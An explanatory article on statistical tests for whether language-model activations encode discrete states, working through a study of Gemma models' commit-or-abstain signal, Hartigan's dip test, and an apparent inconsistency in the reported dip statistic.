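# Testing Whether a Neural Network's Activations Encode Discrete Decisions

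## What it would mean for an activation to be categorical

An activation in a neural network is categorical if it takes one of a few distinct states, with little or nothing in between, and graded if it varies along a continuum. The distinction comes up in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks. Researchers record a language model's activations while it answers a set of questions, reduce them to one number per question, and sometimes find that these numbers fall into two groups. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), for example, describes a "near-categorical" signal in Google's Gemma 4 that indicates whether the model will later commit to its answer or abstain. Calling a signal near-categorical involves several claims, some stronger than others, and the usual statistical tests address only some of them.

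### Activations, probes and projections

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads and adds its output to. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network holds at one layer and one token position while processing an input. In the four base models examined in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), these vectors have between 3,584 and 5,120 entries.

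Points in 5,000 dimensions can't be viewed directly, so researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. The standard choice is logistic regression, which learns a vector of weights *w* and an offset *b*. It gives an activation *x* the score *w*·*x* + *b*, which is the sum of the entries of *x*, each multiplied by its weight, plus the offset. The weights also define a direction in activation space. The projection of an activation is its coordinate along that direction, which equals *w*·*x* when *w* has length one.

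Besides logistic regression, one can find a direction by subtracting the mean activation of one class from the mean of the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the classes, while logistic regression uses every training example to find a direction that classifies well, so its direction may separate the classes more widely.

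Suppose a toy network has activations of three numbers, and a probe has found the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The network answers six questions, and for each one it either commits to its answer or abstains.

| Question | Activation | Projection | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, −3) | 2.0 | commits |
| B | (1, 2, 5) | 2.2 | commits |
| C | (0, 3, 1) | 2.4 | commits |
| D | (2, 4, 0) | 4.4 | abstains |
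| E | (4, 3, 7) | 4.8 | commits |
| F | (3, 4, −2) | 5.0 | abstains |

The projection for question A is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The third number ranges from −3 to 7 across the activations but doesn't affect the result, because its weight is zero. A projection discards every part of an activation at right angles to the chosen direction, which in a real model is nearly all of the activation.

A histogram counts how many projections land in each interval. Here three fall between 2 and 3, none between 3 and 4, and three at 4 or above. That looks like two groups, but six points are far too few to tell, and even fifty may not be enough. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) describes a 1964 exercise in which E. A. Murphy drew twelve histograms, each of fifty random values from a single normal distribution (the bell curve). About eight of the twelve were irregular enough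 to look two-peaked.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two kinds of trial. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive trial scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If abstentions count as positive, the two abstentions and four commitments make eight pairs. Question F scores higher than all four commitments, and question D scores higher than all of them except E. The abstention scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

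AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing the six projections with their ranks, 1 to 6, removes the gap in the middle but leaves AUROC at 0.875. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence of two groups. It also does not show that the network uses what the probe found. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes probing as measuring "information availability in a representation, not causal use".

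### Four claims about two groups

When researchers write that an activation is categorical, or that a model has made a discrete decision, they may mean any of the following.

- Two peaks: the probability density of the projections has two modes. A mode is a local peak of the density, the smooth curve that a histogram would approach with unlimited data.
- Two components: the density is a mixture of two simple distributions, usually normal ones. In symbols, *f*(*x*) = *p* *f*₁(*x*) + (1 − *p*) *f*₂(*x*), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the components and *p* is the mixture weight of *f*₁.
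- Two states: on each single input, the network settles into one of two distinct conditions.
- Binary output: the model does one of two things, such as commit or abstain.

The list may look like a chain in which each claim brings the next with it, but every link can fail.

A single continuous quantity can produce a histogram with two peaks. Suppose a score *s* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and is passed through the logistic function 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. About 23% of the results fall below 0.1, another 23% above 0.9, and only about 5% between 0.45 and 0.55. The histogram has a peak near each end, even though the scores follow one bell curve with no separate groups. A model's probability of picking one of two answers is also a score mapped to between 0 and 1 in this way. Any density can be cut at 0.5 into two halves,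 so the claim that it has two components is meaningful only if it specifies what shape the components must have.

Conversely, failing to find two peaks is weak evidence against two groups, because a mixture of two groups often has only one peak. Textbooks often use the heights of men and women as an example of a distribution with two peaks. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins checked this example against US survey data for people in their twenties, in which men average 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. An equal mixture of two normal curves with those values has a single broad peak. When two normal curves have equal shares and equal standard deviations, their mixture has two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart. Durvasula (2026), in *Modal logic*, stresses that if the mixture itself has one peak, no sample size or number of replications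 will reveal the categories through peaks.

Inferring two states from two components is a bigger step, because a mixture describes a set of trials, while a state belongs to a single trial. For example, a dataset might be half questions about capital cities and half questions about obscure prize-winners. The model commits to an answer every time, and its projections cluster around 0 for the capitals and around 5 for the prize-winners. The distribution then has two peaks and two components, even though there was no decision to encode. The groups come from differences between the questions, or item heterogeneity.

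*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that linear probes identified which of five languages a text was in with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial embedding, in all six models studied. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that activations for English, Chinese and Greek text lie in separate basins, which are regions where the network damps small disturbances. Activations during compliant answers and during refusals also fall into different basins. But the compliant answers were replies to benign requests such as "Why is the sky blue?", and the refusals were replies to harmful ones, so the separation alone doesn't show whether the basins depend on the request or the response.

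Cell biologists have met the same problem with genes that have two stable levels of activity, "on" and "off". They commonly took a two-peaked distribution of protein across a population of cells as a sign of such a switch. *Bistability versus Bimodal Distributions in Gene Regulatory Processes from Population Balance* (Shu, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2011) simulated bacteria that exchange DNA and found that cells without a switch could produce two peaks if they carried different numbers of copies of the relevant DNA, while cells with a switch could produce one peak if they shared an inhibitor in the surrounding liquid. Pooling unlike questions put to a language model raises the same statistical difficulty as pooling unlike cells, though the parallel is loose because questions do not influence one another as cells do.

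According to Mechanistic Validity's *Implementational Mode*, a guide to claims about network internals, a two-peaked distribution may suggest that a component acts as a gate. The claim still needs causal evidence, for example that forcing the component into one mode changes behaviour accordingly.

A system with two internal states need not have a binary output, and its state need not determine its output. *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* sets out the simplest two-state model of human memory, in which a person who sees a familiar face either detects it and calls it "old" or fails to detect it and guesses. If the person detects the face 60% of the time and half of the guesses are "old", they say "old" 80% of the time. The states are real in this model, but either one can produce the answer "old". If the person gives a confidence rating from 1 to 6 instead,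 the output is no longer binary.

A model can give a binary output without having discrete internal states. Suppose an internal score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model abstains whenever the score exceeds 1. The model then abstains on about 16% of questions, and the score predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1, but the distribution has a single peak and is smooth at the threshold. A prompt that permits only two replies also makes the output binary, whatever the activations look like.

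### Three rival accounts

Suppose a histogram shows two apparent groups that match the model's behavior at least roughly. Three explanations are possible.

If the activation is a graded signal with a threshold applied later, it carries a quantity that varies smoothly from input to input, such as the strength of the evidence for an answer. Nothing becomes discrete until a later step compares this quantity with a cut-off. Inputs close to the cut-off are common, and activations just above it hardly differ from those just below it. Any appearance of two groups must then come from chance, a squashing function, or the way the researchers chose the direction.

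Suppose we change one question in small steps, for example by replacing an obscure person with slightly better-known ones. A two-state activation should stay near one value for a while and then jump to another, with few questions leaving it in between. The distribution of activations may not show two peaks, since noise can blur two states into one hump.

The remaining possibility is that the activation is graded but forms two groups because the dataset mixes different kinds of question. Within each kind, the activation varies smoothly, but the averages for the kinds are far apart. The groups may still match the model's behaviour fairly well, because a model will tend to abstain more on the harder kind. Researchers can test for this by looking at one kind of question at a time, since the two groups should then disappear.

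Researchers studying human perception and memory have faced a similar choice for decades, and their results are mixed. In *Perceptual awareness of near-threshold tones scales gradually with auditory cortex activity*, Doll, Dykstra and Gutschalk (2024) played listeners tones that were barely audible in noise. When listeners reported only whether they had heard a tone, missed tones still evoked a weaker brain response. In a second experiment, 17 people rated each tone from 1 (surely absent) to 6 (surely present), and the response shrank gradually as the ratings fell, as a graded signal with a movable criterion predicts.

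Gradual averages are weaker evidence than they look, though. *Multistable and multistep dynamics in neutrophil differentiation*, a paper on the development of white blood cells, explains that if individual cells switch abruptly but at different times, the population average still rises smoothly. Similarly, an average activation that climbs steadily with a model's confidence could come from two discrete states, with a growing share of inputs in the upper one, so the individual trials have to be examined.

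In *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words*, discrete-state models explained people's judgments about pairs of words better than continuous models did, once the comparison accounted for model complexity. The paper adds that the all-or-none states may rest on a continuous memory signal, which the demands of the task turn into discrete steps. A transformer could similarly have a graded signal in its middle layers and a two-state signal in later ones, so a finding about one layer may not hold for the next.

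### Why the answer matters

Monitoring shows most clearly why the distinction matters in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that reduce the residual-stream activations of a whole text to a single score. Anyone who acts on such a score, by blocking a request or calling in a human, has to pick a cut-off. How much the exact cut-off matters depends on whether the activations are categorical or graded.

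With the single bell curve above, lowering the cut-off from 1 to 0.8 raises the share of flagged inputs from 16% to 21%. Any cut-off trades missed cases against false alarms, and a slight drift in the scores after a model update changes the result. If instead 84% of inputs form a bell curve around 0 and 16% form another around 6, both with standard deviation 1, lowering a cut-off of 3 by the same 0.2 raises the flagged share only from 16.1% to 16.2%. If those groups are two states that govern behaviour, the monitor is robust, and it makes sense to say that the model is in one state or the other.

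If the groups are instead two kinds of question, the cut-off will look just as stable, but it will be sorting inputs by topic or wording, and its apparent accuracy will depend on the mix of questions in the test set. Tsatsos found a related weakness in probes for harmful requests. When trained on one set of prompts and applied to another, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of benign but harmful-sounding prompts as unsafe, so they were partly detecting whether a prompt sounds harmful.

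## Two groups in Gemma's activations: the commit-or-abstain study

Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, studied what a language model's stated confidence measures. The experiments suggest that it has more to do with whether the model will keep its answer when later given a chance to withdraw it than with the chance that the answer is right, which is what people usually take it to estimate. Kumaran found the two groups of activations while searching for an internal counterpart of this tendency in two of Google's Gemma models.

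### Answering first, deciding later

The design comes from experiments on rodents. An animal smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial, and waiting is a sign of confidence in its choice.

In Phase 1 of the version for language models, the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single digit. For the activation analyses, the questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, with three wrong options added to each correct answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) uses the same format and gives the example of a question about who won an engineering award in 2010, with the options Michael Sugeno (correct), Kazuo Tanaka (wrong but similar), Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". In a separate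 call, the model then rates how likely its answer is to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Nothing in Phase 1 mentions abstaining.

In Phase 2 the model receives the question again with its earlier answer, and outputs A to commit or B to abstain. A fictitious user then gets the answer if the model commits, or "I don't know" if it abstains. The standard prompt pushes the model towards caution with the words "It's better to be safe than sorry" and a warning that some questions have no correct option, although every question has one.

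Each Gemma model answered 2,000 SimpleQA questions once each, always outputting its most probable token. Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters, answered 57.8% of them correctly and abstained on 15.3%. The older Gemma 3 27B answered 53.8% correctly and abstained on 68.1%. Abstention was only loosely related to error. Gemma 4 abstained on 16.9% of the questions it had answered incorrectly and 14.1% of those it had answered correctly, while the rates for Gemma 3 were 75.1% and 62.2%. The wording of the prompt affected abstention a good deal more. When Kumaran removed the warning, abstention fell to 3.3% in Gemma 4 and 46.4% in Gemma 3.

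Gemma 4's stated confidence predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.80 but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53, close to chance. The probability the model gave its chosen option, after a standard correction for overconfidence, predicted abstention (0.62) and correctness (0.66) about equally well. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects an internal state of "commit-readiness", and looks for that state in the activations.

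### Why the token after the answer

In the transformers studied here, a token's activations can depend only on that token and earlier ones. An activation recorded just after the answer can therefore depend on the question and the answer, but not on any request that follows.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, used this property to test whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for a rating, or does so while answering and stores the result. They tested this mainly in Gemma 3 27B by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to an activation while the model runs. They built the vector from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence trials. Adding it at the newline right after the answer changed the rating the model later gave, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the last token before the rating also changed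 the rating, but the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. Adding it at the token just after the newline had no effect.

Kumaran and colleagues also swapped activations between questions. When they replaced the newline activation from a high-confidence question with one from a low-confidence question, the model's rating dropped, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence questions did not have this effect. They conclude that the model stores a confidence signal at the newline and retrieves it when asked. Probes alone would not have singled out the newline, because they could also read confidence from several tokens where steering had no effect. Steering at the last token of the answer did work, but the team set that token aside because it is part of the answer and so mixes confidence with content.

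In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to check its own answers to trivia questions. A probe on the activation at the same newline position also predicted, with an AUROC of 0.986, whether the model would accept or reject its answer, although the instruction to check came later in the prompt.

The earlier abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues used the last token before the answer. In that study "abstain" was a fifth option alongside the four answers, so the model made its choice at the very next token. The new design separates the answer from the decision to stand by it. Also, in the work on stated confidence, steering at the token before the answer had not changed the later rating. For these reasons, the token after the answer was the natural place to look.

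In Gemma 4, this token is the chat format's end-of-turn marker. Kumaran treats it as the counterpart of the newline in Gemma 3. The experiments that established the newline's role covered Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Magistral Small, so the marker's role in Gemma 4 is inferred by analogy.

Kumaran recorded the activations in a separate pass, rather than while the model was writing its answers. In this pass, the model read a prompt containing the question, the options and the line "Your previous answer:" followed by the digit it had chosen. A transformer computes the same activations whether it wrote the preceding text or only reads it, provided that the text is identical. Here the text differed slightly, because the Phase 1 prompt has no "Your previous answer:" line. Strictly speaking, then, the activations show the model's state as it reads its answer back, though they still come before any mention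 of abstaining.

### What the probes could predict

Kumaran trained two logistic-regression probes on these activations at every layer. The correctness probe predicted whether the answer was right, and the decision probe predicted whether the model would abstain in Phase 2. Both used five-fold cross-validation, in which the trials were split into five parts and each part was scored by a probe trained on the other four, so no probe scored a trial it was trained on.

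In Gemma 4, the decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 38, while the correctness probe levelled off at about 0.66. In Gemma 3, the decision probe peaked at 0.95 at layer 32 and the correctness probe at 0.64 at layer 35. Both models' activations after the answer therefore carry far more information about whether the model will commit or abstain than about whether its answer is right.

A probe might only be picking up information already present in the model's confidence. To check, Kumaran predicted abstention from the two kinds of stated confidence (the ten-step rating and a number from 0 to 100) and the option probability together. In Gemma 4, this baseline's AUROC was about 0.12 lower than the decision probe's. For Gemma 3, the paper gives a baseline of 0.65, which would put the probe 0.30 ahead. That baseline is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the ten-step rating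 alone predicts Gemma 3's abstentions with an AUROC of 0.79. The probe's AUROC is about 0.16 higher than that rating's.

As a control, Kumaran trained the same probes on Gemma 4's activations at the last token of the question. The decision probe reached 0.68 there and the correctness probe 0.53. Kumaran argues from this that the decision signal reflects more than the question and emerges largely after the model has answered. Some of the signal is already present at the end of the question, since 0.68 is well above chance. The control token also comes before the list of options, so the rise from 0.68 to 0.94 could reflect what the model learned from the options as well as its commitment to one of them.

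The two probes' weight vectors are also almost exactly perpendicular in Gemma 4, with a cosine of −0.01. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this value shows that the probes found different things but does not suggest any special arrangement. In an analysis of variance, the later decision accounted for 49% of the variance in the decision probe's output after controlling for correctness. Correctness accounted for only about 6% of the variance in the correctness probe's output.

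### The shape of the projections

Kumaran projected all 2,000 of Gemma 4's activations at layer 38 onto the decision probe's direction to see whether the trials form two groups. Kumaran reports that the AUROC comes from held-out trials, but does not say whether the projected trials were also held out when the direction was trained.

Hartigan's dip test, which tests whether a sample could come from a distribution with one peak, gave a dip statistic of 0.13 and a p-value below one in a million. Kumaran then fitted a single normal distribution and a mixture of two, and compared them by BIC, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. The mixture did better by 348 points.

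The next figure measures how far apart the two components are. If their means are μ₁ and μ₂ and their standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the separation is

(μ₂ − μ₁) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2).

The denominator is a kind of average of the two standard deviations, and the paper calls the result a distance in pooled standard deviations. For Gemma 4, this distance is 3.06. Two normal curves of equal width that far apart overlap a little, with about 6% of each lying beyond the midpoint between them.

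The components also closely match the model's behaviour. Their mixture weights are 84.3% and 15.7%, while the model committed on 84.7% of the 2,000 sampled questions and abstained on 15.3%. Each component's mean is within 0.02 standard deviations of the mean projection of the corresponding trials (commit or abstain). Kumaran calls this match the most striking part of the result.

Gemma 3 shows the same pattern less sharply. At layer 32, its dip statistic is 0.051, again with a p-value below one in a million, and the separation is 2.19. Two normal curves of equal width at that distance would each have about 14% of their area beyond the midpoint. The mixture weights are 32.8% and 67.2%, compared with behavioural shares of 31.9% for committing and 68.2% for abstaining. The component means on the projection axis are −2.67 and 1.31, while the commit and abstain trials average −3.11 and 1.45. Based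 on the reported separation, these differ by roughly 0.24 and 0.08 pooled standard deviations, so the means match less closely than in Gemma 4. The paper gives no BIC difference for Gemma 3.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of the projection | 38 | 32 |
| AUROC, later decision | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| AUROC, correctness (best layer) | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Dip statistic | 0.13 | 0.051 |
| BIC difference in favour of two components | 348 | not reported |
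| Separation, in pooled standard deviations | 3.06 | 2.19 |
| Mixture weights (commit / abstain) | 84.3% / 15.7% | 32.8% / 67.2% |
| Behavioural shares (commit / abstain) | 84.7% / 15.3% | 31.9% / 68.2% |

### Steering the decision

Everything so far is correlational. To find out whether the state after the answer affects the decision, Kumaran steered Gemma 4 during Phase 2.

The steering vector came from activations recorded after the answer. Kumaran took the difference of means between the 100 trials with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest. Doing the same with the probability of the chosen option gave another vector. The two overlapped, with cosines between 0.35 and 0.48 in layers 31 to 40, so an effect of the first might really have belonged to the second. Kumaran removed the overlap by subtraction. If *v* is the stated-confidence vector and *u* is the option-probability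 vector scaled to length one, the remainder is

*v* − (*v*·*u*) *u*,

which is at right angles to *u*. In Gemma 3 the two vectors were so nearly parallel, with a cosine of about 0.80 at layer 32, that the remainder would have been hard to interpret, and Kumaran did not run the experiment there.

Kumaran then added the remainder to the activation at the last token of the Phase 2 prompt, where the model is about to output A or B. The addition was made at one layer at a time, from layer 31 to layer 40, and scaled to 12% of the activation's length. This was the smallest strength that reliably changed behaviour, and the paper reports no others. The test covered 200 questions not used to build the vectors.

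Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence raised its abstention rate more than steering it towards high confidence lowered it, perhaps because the model abstained so rarely without steering. Steering with the part of the option-probability vector at right angles to stated confidence also shifted abstention. Kumaran and colleagues had earlier found a large effect of this kind in Gemma 3, using a vector based on option probabilities. Gemma 3 abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

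These experiments are good evidence that directions related to confidence influence whether the model abstains. They don't show that the underlying state is discrete, because steering would also shift abstention if the signal were graded and only later compared with a threshold. Kumaran also didn't steer along the direction in which the two groups appeared. That direction came from the decision probe, whereas the steering vector came from stated confidence and was added at a different token.

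### From the numbers to a "near-categorical" signal

Kumaran concludes that Gemma 4's state after the answer is a "near-categorical commit/abstain signal" and "not merely a graded confidence gradient". The paper uses milder wording for Gemma 3, describing a "strongly structured commit/abstain axis".

This goes further than the earlier abstention study, in which Kumaran and colleagues described abstention as a soft threshold on graded confidence. In their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the chance of abstaining fell gradually, by about 12 percentage points for every 10-point rise in confidence, and crossed 50% at a confidence of about 77%. Those results show that a graded account was already available, but they concern behaviour in a different model, so they don't contradict a two-state activation in Gemma 4.

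Getting from the reported numbers to the conclusion that the model holds a near-discrete decision requires several premises. The paper argues for most of them but leaves premise 5 and much of premise 6 implicit.

1. **The projections have more than one peak.** The evidence is the dip test, which rejects a single peak in both models.
2. **Two normal components describe the projections better than one.** The BIC difference of 348 supports this for Gemma 4.
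3. **The components are far enough apart that few questions fall between them.** The evidence is the separation of 3.06 in Gemma 4 and 2.19 in Gemma 3.
4. **One component corresponds to the questions on which the model will commit, and the other to those on which it will abstain.** Here the paper relies on the match between mixture weights and behavioural shares, and between the means.
5. **The gap between the groups is a feature of the activations.** It must not result from the choice of direction, which Kumaran obtained by training a probe to separate commit trials from abstain trials.
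6. **The groups are two states of the model, and not two kinds of question.** A model computes the same activations every time it reads the same input, as Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) note in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. The spread of the projections therefore comes entirely from differences between the 2,000 prompts. The nearest thing to evidence for this premise is the control at the end of the question.
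7. **The groups are present before the model is asked to decide.** The position of the token guarantees this, since the activation cannot depend on a prompt that the model has not yet read.
8. **The model uses this signal when it decides.** The steering experiment supports this indirectly, through a related direction.

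## Tests for more than one peak

The argument about Gemma starts from the premise that the projections have more than one peak. A histogram can't establish this, because its bumps depend on the width of the bars and, in small samples, on chance. Kumaran used Hartigan's dip test, which doesn't need bars or smoothing. Silverman's test and the bimodality coefficient are common alternatives.

### How the dip test works

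Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, based their test on the cumulative distribution function *F*(*x*), the share of values at or below *x*. For a sample of *n* different values, *F* rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/*n*, one at each value. It rises steeply where the values are close together and stays nearly flat where they are sparse.

If a distribution has one peak, its density rises up to the peak and falls after it. Its cumulative distribution therefore gets steeper up to the peak (it is convex) and flatter afterwards (concave), forming a stretched S. *Selective Clustering Annotated using Modes of Projections* (Greene, Finak and Gottardo, 2018) describes a two-peaked distribution as two of these S-shapes joined at the valley between the peaks.

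The dip statistic measures how far the data are from the nearest single S:

*D* = min over *G* of ( max over *x* of |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| ),

where *G* can be any one-peaked distribution. For each *G*, one finds the largest vertical gap between it and the staircase. The dip is the smallest value that this largest gap can take.

The calculation can't try every one-peaked distribution, so it uses two helper curves. The greatest convex minorant is the highest convex curve that never rises above the staircase, like a string pulled tight against it from below. The least concave majorant is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the staircase. If *G* has its peak at *m*, it must be convex to the left of *m* and concave to the right. MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2015), a course handout, proves that the closest convex curve on the left is the minorant raised by half its largest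 distance from the staircase. The closest concave curve on the right is the majorant lowered by half its largest distance from the staircase. The curve must also not drop where the two parts join. A computer searches over peak positions for the best fit. Greene and colleagues point out that the helper curves take little computation and have no settings for the user to choose.

The dip of *n* different values is at least 1/(2*n*), because a smooth curve crossing a step of height 1/*n* must miss the top or bottom of the step by at least half its height. The dip of any sample is at most 0.25, which it reaches when half of the values are at one point and half at another.

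Calculating a p-value requires knowing how large the dip tends to be when the distribution has only one peak. That depends on which one-peaked distribution is used, and Hartigan and Hartigan chose the uniform distribution. Its density is flat, so a random sample from it strays from a one-peaked shape more easily than a sample from a bell curve does. The p-value is the share of uniform samples of the same size whose dip is at least as large as the observed one. *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality* (Maechler and Ringach, 2025), the manual for a widely used software package, gives a table based on 1,000,001 uniform samples for each sample size it covers.

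### An example with four numbers

For the values 0, 1, 9 and 10, the empirical cumulative distribution function rises to 0.25 at 0, 0.5 at 1, 0.75 at 9 and 1 at 10.

Suppose *G* has its peak at 9. Then it must be convex up to that point. A string pulled tight from below runs straight from height 0 at *x* = 0 to height 0.5 just before *x* = 9, with a slope of 1/18. It is farthest from the staircase at *x* = 1, where the staircase has reached 0.5 and the string only 0.056, a distance of 0.444. Raising the string by half that distance reduces the largest gap to 0.222. *G* can easily stay within 0.222 of the staircase to the right of 9. No other peak position gives a smaller gap, so the dip is 2/9, or about 0.222.

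Extending the raised string to the right in a straight line gives the cumulative distribution function of a uniform distribution from −4 to 14. Comparing this function with the staircase at each value confirms the result.

| Value | Staircase just before | Staircase at the value | Uniform from −4 to 14 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.278 | 0.222 |
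| 9 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.722 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.778 | 0.222 |

With only four values, the p-value can be calculated exactly. The dip reaches 2/9 only if the middle gap is at least eight times as long as each of the outer gaps. Four random draws from a uniform distribution meet this condition with probability 1/45, so the p-value is 0.022. The evenly spaced values 0, 3, 6 and 9 have a dip of 0.125, the minimum for four values, so their p-value is 1.

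### A limit on the dip

If the larger group has one peak, the dip is at most half the smaller group's share of the data, so it can't come near 0.25 when one group is much smaller than the other. This limit follows from the dip's definition in a few steps, though Kumaran's paper doesn't use it.

Let the smaller group have share *p* and cumulative distribution *F*₂, and let the larger group have a one-peaked distribution *F*₁. The whole dataset then has the distribution

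*F* = (1 − *p*) *F*₁ + *p* *F*₂.

Now replace the smaller group with a uniform distribution *U*, centred on the data but enormously wider:

*G* = (1 − *p*) *F*₁ + *p* *U*.

Spreading the smaller group so thinly adds a low, flat layer to the density of the larger group, which creates no new peak. *G* therefore has one peak, and it is one of the candidates in the definition of the dip. Its distance from *F* is

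|*F* − *G*| = *p* |*F*₂ − *U*|.

Because *U* is so wide, it stays very close to 1/2 across the whole range of the data. *F*₂ lies between 0 and 1, so the two differ by hardly more than 1/2. Beyond the data, *F*₂ is 0 on the left, where *U* is below 1/2, and 1 on the right, where *U* is above 1/2, so the difference is no larger there. As *U* gets wider, the largest gap between *F* and *G* shrinks towards *p*/2 or less. The dip is the smallest gap that any one-peaked distribution can achieve, so

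*D* ≤ *p*/2.

With two groups of equal size, this gives the general maximum of 0.25.

### The Gemma 4 dip is too large

In Gemma 4, the smaller group's weight of 15.7% allows a dip of at most 0.079 if the larger group has one peak, but Kumaran reports 0.13. A dip of 0.13 would require the smaller group to make up at least 26% of the trials. Gemma 3's figures are consistent, since the smaller group's weight of 32.8% allows a dip of up to 0.164 and the reported dip is 0.051.

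Sampling error is too small to explain the difference. The dip of a sample can exceed the dip of the underlying distribution by at most the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, as an inequality in Greene and colleagues' paper shows. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, use a standard result about that gap. For *N* independent values, the chance that it exceeds ε is at most

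2 exp(−2*N*ε²).

With 2,000 trials, the gap exceeds 0.030 at most 5% of the time. It would have to exceed 0.051 to raise the dip from 0.079 to 0.13, and the chance of that is at most about one in 20,000. Even if Kumaran rounded the dip up from 0.125, the chance is below one in 2,000.

A variant of the argument needs no assumption about sampling. The staircase for all 2,000 trials is an exact weighted sum of one staircase for the commit trials and one for the abstain trials, which make up 15.3%. If the commit trials have a dip *D*₁ of their own, the same construction gives

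*D* ≤ (1 − *p*) *D*₁ + *p*/2.

With *D* = 0.13 and *p* = 0.153, the commit trials alone must have a dip of at least 0.06. That is larger than the dip of the whole Gemma 3 sample, and far larger than chance would produce in about 1,700 trials drawn from a one-peaked distribution.

The fitted components make the mismatch worse. Two normal curves of equal width with shares of 84.3% and 15.7% produce a second peak only if their means are more than about 3.1 standard deviations apart. The reported separation is 3.06, so if the components have equal widths, the fitted density has one peak with a shoulder, and its dip is zero. A narrower small component would produce a second peak, but the limit of 0.079 would still apply. Two equal-width normal curves with Gemma 3's weights and separation also produce only one peak, so they can't account for the dip of 0.051 either.

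There are at least two possible explanations. One is that the larger group in Gemma 4 may have more than one peak because the commit trials might fall into subgroups, for instance by topic or by which of the four digits the model had just given as its answer. If so, the projections do have several peaks, but the split between "commit" and "abstain" doesn't explain all of them, and a mixture of two normal curves is the wrong description.

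The other possible explanation is that Kumaran ran the dip test on different numbers from those behind the mixture weights. According to the paper's methods section, the test used the projections onto the decision probe's direction. But Kumaran also stored each trial's predicted probability of abstaining for "structural analyses", and these probabilities came from five separately trained probes. Pooling the five probes' scores could split the commit trials into more than one peak if the probes' scales differ. Using probabilities instead of projections would not explain the result by itself, because the limit applies to any quantity for which the larger group has one peak. A subsample with equal numbers of commit and abstain trials could easily give a dip of 0.13, but Kumaran doesn't mention one when describing the test.

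The 0.13 figure comes from the June 2026 version of the paper. The paper's interpretation requires two one-peaked groups with the reported weights, but two such groups can't produce the reported dip. Gemma 4's projections could still have more than one peak, since a dip well below 0.079 would be highly significant with 2,000 trials. Anyone with the data could narrow down the explanation for the discrepancy by running the dip test on the commit trials alone.

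### Close groups, small groups and ties

Like any search for peaks, the dip test misses groups that merge into a single peak, such as the heights of men and women. It can also miss two distinct peaks when the sample is small. Maechler and Ringach's manual gives an example of two groups of 50 values each, drawn from normal distributions three standard deviations apart. The combined distribution has two clear peaks, but the manual notes that the test usually fails to find them at that sample size.

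The dip test can easily miss a very small group, even one far from the rest. Suppose a model abstains on 20 of 2,000 questions, and the projections of those 20 lie far from the others. The group is 1% of the sample, so it can add at most 0.005 to the dip, and chance alone often produces a dip that large in samples of this size. The test would usually not reject a single peak, even though a histogram would clearly show the separate cluster. For a model that rarely abstains, a non-significant dip is therefore almost no evidence against two states.

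Ties cause the opposite error. The MIT handout proves that the dip is at least half the share of the second most common value. This matters for quantities such as stated confidence, which takes only a few values. If 60% of a model's ratings are "Almost certain" and 25% are "Highly likely", the dip is at least 0.125, even though the scale has no rating between the two. Greene and colleagues avoid this by replacing tied values with random ones, spread over the space between the neighbouring values, before they run the test. Projections of activations rarely have many exact ties unless they are heavily rounded.

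### What the p-value means

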